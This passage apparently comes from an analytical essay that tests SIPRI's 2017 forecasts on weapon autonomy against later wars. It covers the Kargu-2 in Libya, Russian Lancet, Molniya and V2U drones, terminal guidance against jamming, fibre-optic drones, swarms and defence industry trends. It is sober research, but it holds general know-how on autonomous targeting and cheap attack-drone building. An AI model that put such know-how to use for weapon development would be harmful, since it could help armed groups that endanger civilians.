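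| Arms companies will remain central in supplying autonomy to armed forces | 109–110 | No time limit; assumes that civilian technology needs modification and that large civilian firms have little incentive to do military work |

The forecast about upgrades is the easiest to check because it compares two routes and runs until about 2037. It is only a claim about which route is "more likely", so a few new autonomous aircraft would not refute it. Its reasoning was already doubtful for some countries in 2017. It depends on stagnant or falling budgets in the United States, Israel and four European countries, but the study's own table shows that military spending rose by 91 per cent in Russia and an estimated 132 per cent in China between 2006 and 2015.

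The expectation about machine learning could also be proved clearly wrong if armed forces fielded weapons that used it before anyone had solved the verification problem. However, "near future" is vague, and on page 18 the study describes the use of deep learning to train target recognition as a "near-term" development that delegates should examine. Boulanin and Verbruggen may have expected research soon and deployment later. They were most worried about weapons that learn in use, but their wording covers machine learning in general, so a deployed weapon with a neural network that no longer learns should count against their expectation.

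The forecast of slow adoption is much harder to disprove because it makes an exception for a major war. It would fail only if autonomy spread quickly without one. The study also doesn't define "slow" or a modern military. It does add, in its conclusions on page 117, that small platforms would lead the adoption of autonomy in the short term, which at least indicates where to look for change first.

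The expectation about human judgment combines a forecast with a statement of law, and an army that broke the law would not show that the law had changed. "Control or oversight" covers both a person who approves each attack and one who can only abort it. The forecast can be tested if it means that people will in fact choose the targets of most attacks. The study supports a reading close to this on page 82, where it predicts that armed forces would "continue to want and need" control over their weapons in the near and middle term.

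The study reports what many experts thought "could" happen with cooperating machines, and one of the works it cites dates from 2005. There was real progress, such as a 2016 American test in which three fighter jets released 103 small drones that flew as a swarm. The warning about operators is a judgment about safety, based on a 2010 book chapter by the researchers Robin Murphy and Jenny Burke. At the time, a military drone typically needed several people and a ground robot two. The warning fits hobby drones badly, since one person could already fly them. The study also describes a 2016 naval exercise in which a single operator supervised 13 boats. This makes the warning look dated even for 2017, though an exercise doesn't prove that the arrangement would be safe in battle.

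The expectation about small systems was already partly true when it was written, because anyone could buy a small drone and attach a weapon to it. The study's examples of what these drones could do on their own are mostly about navigation, so wide access to them does not imply wide access to autonomous targeting. The expectation that very few states would have stealth combat drones is more definite and could turn out to be wrong.

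The claim about arms companies can't be tested because "central" is too vague. It is also unclear whether a young firm that makes military software counts as an arms company or a challenger to the old ones. The assumption about large civilian firms is more useful because one can check whether they kept avoiding military work.

### The Predator and the testing bottleneck

The study's weakest argument is that a lack of testing methods would hold autonomy back. Boulanin and Verbruggen note on page 69 that some armed forces had bypassed formal tests when they needed a weapon urgently. They cite the US Air Force, which deployed the Predator drone although it had failed its operational test. They mention this in two sentences and do not adjust their conclusion to account for it.

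The Air Force was already using Predator drones over Kosovo in 1999, before their operational test in October 2000. The Pentagon's test office reported in 2001 that the system was "not operationally effective or suitable", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Little Predator That Could*. It located targets poorly, its communications were ineffective and rain limited its use. The test had covered only the surveillance version. In November 2001, a CIA Predator fired missiles that helped destroy an al-Qaeda compound near Kabul. One in eight of the Air Force's Predators crashed within six months, yet the president's 2003 budget plan included $158 million to buy 22 more and upgrade the others, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Problems plague spy plane despite Afghan successes*.

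The Air Force did much the same with the Predator's successor, the Reaper. It sent the aircraft to US Central Command before any dedicated operational testing, according to *MQ-9 Reaper Hunter Killer Armed Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS)*, from the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E).

Neither case shows that an armed force would accept software that might choose the wrong target. People flew the Predator remotely, and its known faults involved weather, cameras and communications. But both cases show that a failed or missing test stops a weapon only if commanders would rather wait for a better one, which they may not want to do in a war.

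Boulanin and Verbruggen allow only one exception to their forecast about machine learning, which is that engineers solve some of the verification problems. They leave out the possibility that an armed force could decide to use weapons that nobody had fully verified. They accept on page 73 that a major war could overcome the military's cultural resistance to autonomy, but they do not apply the same reasoning to its testing standards. This omission matters most for small, disposable drones, because losing one costs little and endangers no crew. They also expected autonomy to spread first in these weapons.

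## What weapons used since 2017 show

Wars since 2017 are the best test of what Boulanin and Verbruggen expected, but the evidence is weakest on the most important question, whether a person approved a given attack. UN investigators usually arrive months after an attack. Engineers can take a crashed drone apart and sometimes read its software, but the wreckage rarely shows which mode its operators had chosen, as with the Harop. A drone with no receiver is an exception, because nobody could have steered it after launch. Operators know what they did, but armies decide which of them can give interviews. Manufacturers tend to advertise autonomy to buyers and may deny it after bad publicity, and governments at war choose which figures to publish.

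### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2020, Turkish-backed troops of Libya's UN-backed government routed the forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar near Tripoli. The UN report *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021) says that combat drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down retreating soldiers and supply convoys. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish loitering munition with four rotors. According to the panel, these systems were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator.

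Some news reports treated this as the first killing by an autonomous weapon, but the panel did not claim that. The ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* contains the full passage. The word "or" in it means that piloted combat drones could have carried out any of the attacks, and "programmed to" describes a capability that the operators may not have used. The ICRC notes that an operator can also fly the Kargu-2 manually. The panel added that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" from both kinds of weapon, but it did not attribute any particular death to a Kargu-2.

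*The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), from the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, therefore describes only a "possible use" of autonomous weapons. The manufacturer, STM, denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. Although the panel's account is reasonable evidence that the Kargu-2 was in Libya, it only weakly supports the claim that anyone let the drone choose a target.

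### Loitering munitions in Ukraine

There is much more evidence from Ukraine, though most of it comes from the two armies and their suppliers. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) draws on Russian policy documents, more than 150 Telegram channels and interviews with Ukrainian soldiers. Kateryna Bondar works at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, and used to advise the Ukrainian government.

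The Lancet, one of Russia's main loitering munitions, comes from ZALA Aero, a manufacturer linked to the arms company Kalashnikov. A reconnaissance drone sends video to a ground station, where the crew choose a target and send its coordinates and picture to the Lancet. One operator said in an interview that he could switch on an AI aid called "Ira" for the final approach. Bondar connects this name with IRRA, software that ZALA's civilian drones use to inspect energy infrastructure and find wildfires. ZALA also appears to have retrained the Lancet's neural networks on more and better images. If so, machine learning helps guide a weapon in regular use, but a person still picks the target.

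Outsiders can overestimate a weapon's autonomy as well as underestimate it. ZALA announced that a Lancet had hit a fast Ukrainian naval drone, which might suggest that software had steered its final approach. Ukrainian specialists who studied the video told CSIS that the flight path looked more like a human pilot's.

The American Switchblade, a loitering munition used by small infantry units, reached Ukraine in 2022. It could not stay in the air long enough to qualify for SIPRI's dataset. The operator, rather than software, chooses the target while watching video from the munition, and can call off the attack during the dive.

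### Jamming and terminal guidance

Piloted drones became far more numerous than either of these weapons. The pilot typically wears video goggles and flies a small aircraft carrying an explosive charge into a vehicle, a trench or a soldier. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said that drones accounted for 95 per cent of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). That figure covers all drones, with or without autonomy.

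Such a drone is easiest to jam just before it strikes, because it is flying low, far from its pilot and close to the enemy's jammers. Terminal guidance deals with this problem. On the Molniya, a cheap Russian drone with a foam and plywood airframe, the operator finds a target on the video and locks on to it. Onboard software then follows the target from one camera image to the next and corrects the flight path, so the drone continues its attack if the radio link fails.

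According to Bondar, the Molniya's software follows an object that moves and stands out from its background, without recognising it as a tank. Tracking an object this way is much easier than finding a target, because a person has already decided what the object is. A weapon that searches for its own target has to tell a military vehicle from a civilian one when nobody has looked at either. But terminal guidance does weaken human control in one respect, because after the link fails nobody can abort the attack if a civilian appears or the software starts following the wrong object.

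Russia and Ukraine had both increased their work on drones with machine vision since at least mid-2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. In June 2025, the institute judged that these drones still needed an operator to identify targets. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* similarly describes Ukraine's autonomy as partial, with human oversight still critical in decisions to attack.

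### How many drones, and how often they hit

The best figures on quantity are for Russia, whose forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones in September 2025, compared with roughly 400 Lancets. Price is one reason for the difference. Bondar puts a Lancet at about $50,000 and the first Molniyas at about $300, rising to $5,000 for a version with better cameras and a satellite link. Every mass-produced Molniya now has basic AI functions, but this doesn't show how often the software steered the final approach or how common it is on other drones in the war.

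Published hit rates are rough estimates. According to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*, an unnamed Ukrainian official told Reuters in the summer of 2024 that manually controlled drones hit their targets 30 to 50 per cent of the time, and predicted that AI could raise this to 80 per cent. According to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* (2025), Bondar wrote in March 2025 that drones with AI could often succeed with one or two per target instead of eight or nine.

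These estimates disagree about how well pilots did without AI. A hit rate of 30 to 50 per cent means that a pilot needs two or three drones per hit on average, while needing eight or nine means a success rate of only about 11 to 13 per cent. Perhaps Bondar was counting destroyed targets, which can take several hits, or had less successful units in mind. Both estimates suggest that the software helps, but the success rate with it could be anywhere from less than double to several times the old rate. The official's figure of 80 per cent was only a forecast.

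### Cables instead of software

Pilots can also defeat jamming without autonomy. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass cable behind it, which carries the video and the pilot's commands, so there is no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that these models now make up 70 per cent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The National Guard may not be typical of the whole army, but it has shifted heavily towards a technology that lets a person watch and steer until impact.

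The cable adds weight, which leaves less room for explosives and shortens the flight. Bondar argues that the Molniya's software resists jamming about as well without these drawbacks. But the cables are getting longer. *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long* (Safronov, 2026) reports that a Chinese company was selling reels of up to 100 kilometres on the Russian market in November 2026. That exceeds the Molniya-2's 80-kilometre range, though a drone may not be able to carry such a reel that far along with a useful warhead. Jamming therefore gives armed forces a good reason to adopt terminal guidance but doesn't force them to, at least at shorter ranges.

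### The V2U and the missing modem

Russia's V2U may be a weapon that searches for its own targets. It carries a warhead of up to three kilograms over 40 to 60 kilometres and navigates by comparing camera images with stored photographs of the terrain. It contains a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer, and reportedly uses it to run YOLOv5, a freely available neural network for detecting objects in images.

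Russian V2U strike drones that Ukrainian forces recovered in June and July 2025 had mobile network modems. An operator could take manual control through a Ukrainian SIM card, according to United24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia’s AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone*. V2Us recovered in October and November had no modem or other means of communication. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous system in combat. In 2025, Bondar was still saying that there were no "killer robots" on the battlefield in Ukraine, according to Nover's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*.

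The missing modem is strong evidence that nobody could intervene after launch. It is weaker evidence that the drone chose its targets, because a drone without a link could also fly to a fixed point and crash there. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* similarly cautions that the components would allow the V2U to find and attack soldiers by itself only if its developers had trained the software well.

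Bondar's most striking example is a May 2025 attack in which seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. But V2Us recovered the following month still had modems, so people may have directed the attack.

### The attack in Zaporizhzhia

The evidence is better for an attack on 6 July 2026, when a Russian drone killed a 19-year-old student and two men at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation of the attack. The drone was a Molniya, flying in a group of about six that sent no radio signals. Ukrainian investigators found cameras and Nvidia minicomputers in the drones but no antennas. One computer was unencrypted, and the investigators said its code showed which kinds of target the drone had been trained to attack.

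They believe that an operator programs such a drone to fly to a particular place, like a petrol station, and that the software then picks a target there, like a propane tank. If they are right, a person chose the petrol station and the software chose the exact target, much as the British Brimstone missile searches an area assigned by a person. The operator still could not see who was at the station when the drone arrived, and nobody could stop the attack.

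Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop. That is doubtful because Bondar had already written in April that the V2U had caused civilian casualties. The article's evidence comes from officials of a country at war. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, but the article has no pictures of the wreckage of the one that killed the three people.

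Ukraine is running similar tests. Fedorov said its forces were trying out systems in Crimea that select targets independently, though there were no reports of deaths. According to Meduza, both countries had until then used machine vision on a large scale only after an operator picked the target.

### Swarms in combat

The V2U is also the main evidence for Russian swarms. Six or seven of them fly together at different heights, and if air defences hit one, the others reportedly scatter and regroup. Their wings are painted with distinctive markings, from which Bondar infers that the drones may use their cameras to recognise one another. This would let them coordinate without radio. Drones that follow the same programmed route could also look like a swarm from the ground.

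From 2021 the Russian company Kronshtadt promoted an uncrewed combat aircraft called Grom that would direct up to ten small drones and reassign their tasks in flight. In 2023 it brought in another manufacturer to develop swarm software. Bondar found no public evidence that anyone had used such a swarm in the war, and Ukrainian soldiers could not confirm that anyone had. Russia readily tries out unfinished weapons in combat, so there would probably have been signs of Kronshtadt's system if it had worked.

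Ukraine has used a simpler form of coordination. In 2025 an officer told the Wall Street Journal that his unit had used software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer more than a hundred times, usually with three drones. People chose the target and gave the order, and the drones coordinated their timing. This lets a small crew direct several aircraft, but the officer's count of missions doesn't show how safely the software works.

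### From garages to mass production

Small drones can spread quickly in a war, as the Molniya did. Volunteers and civilian engineers built the first ones in garages, and reports of their use in combat began in May 2024. The Russian state then paid for mass production, and sixteen months later its forces were launching more than 2,000 in a month. In 2017 Boulanin and Verbruggen expected slow, bureaucratic procurement to delay autonomy, and they thought this was unlikely to change soon.

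SIPRI's 2017 study was right that armed forces would resist change. Bondar writes that many Russian commanders were slow to adapt to drones, and that those who wanted change often had to act without support from above. Volunteer groups supplied equipment and training until the defence ministry copied their methods. In August 2024 the ministry set up a centre called Rubicon, which fights with drones and trains other units. In 2025 Russia created a separate branch of its armed forces for uncrewed systems.

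The war also reduced two technical obstacles identified in the 2017 study. One was testing. Russia tends to fund mass production of a drone after the design has proved itself in combat, so combat partly replaces formal tests. It shows whether a drone reaches its target, but it is a poor way to measure how often the software would mistake a civilian car for a military one. The other obstacle was the shortage of training images. Ukraine trained publicly available AI models on classified battlefield data, according to Breaking Defense. Kronshtadt offers a system called Mushtra-E that retrains a drone's recognition software on footage from the user's own aircraft and then reinstalls it. Although the software does not learn in flight, frequent retraining creates a similar problem for testing.

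The Molniya also shows that a group needs little money or equipment to build an attack drone. Even the minicomputers in the drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia cost only a few hundred dollars each. Nvidia does not sell them in Russia, but they are available from resellers, according to Semafor. A terrorist group would still have to develop and train the software, without an army's supply of images or a front line to practise on.

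### Uncrewed combat aircraft

Large combat drones have spread much more slowly. In 2017 Boulanin and Verbruggen doubted that American, British and French prototypes would soon lead to purchases. The United States has since returned to the idea with new designs. In April 2024 the US Air Force chose General Atomics and Anduril to build prototypes of a drone that would fly alongside crewed fighters, and both aircraft flew in 2025. The Air Force has also tested a modified F-16 flown by AI, which is closer to the upgrades that Boulanin and Verbruggen thought more likely.

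Turkey and Russia have also flown combat drones. The Turkish company Baykar first flew its jet-powered Kızılelma in December 2022. Russia sent its large S-70 over eastern Ukraine, where a Russian fighter shot it down in October 2024, apparently because its operators had lost control of it. None of these flights shows that the aircraft can choose their own targets.

Some weapons have also proved less autonomous than advertised. Kronshtadt presented its Orion drone as a step towards autonomy. Ukrainian forces repeatedly shot Orions down, and specialists who examined the wreckage found no advanced computer for running AI. Bondar classes the Orion as an ordinary piloted aircraft with some automated assistance. Kronshtadt's Grom drone was still in development in 2024, and by August 2025 industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy.

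### Arms companies, start-ups and AI firms

Newer companies, such as Anduril, founded in 2017, have taken on work that once went mainly to established arms manufacturers. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, started the drone company Perennial Autonomy, which The Insider's *General AI* (2026) describes as a key player in the use of AI on the Ukrainian front. The American data company Palantir also works with Ukraine's armed forces. At least 200 Ukrainian companies are developing AI for military use, according to Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*.

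The older arms industry still matters. Kalashnikov has a stake in the Lancet through ZALA, and in August 2025 it agreed to help Project Archangel, a volunteer drone group, choose independent designs for mass production. Bondar finds that Russia has integrated AI most successfully in companies that sell to both civilian and military customers, because they have more data and chances to test their software.

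Large technology companies have become less reluctant to do military work. In 2018, after staff protests, Google decided to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video, and promised not to develop AI for weapons. OpenAI agreed in December 2024 to work with Anduril on defences against drones, and Google dropped its promise in February 2025.

But a technology company's refusal does not keep its products out of weapons. Bondar counted 705 components relevant to AI in Russian uncrewed systems, and American companies had made 57 per cent of the processors, mostly ordinary commercial parts. Russian developers also take AI models that Western and Chinese companies have released for anyone to download, including Meta's Llama and China's Qwen and DeepSeek, and adapt them for government and military use.
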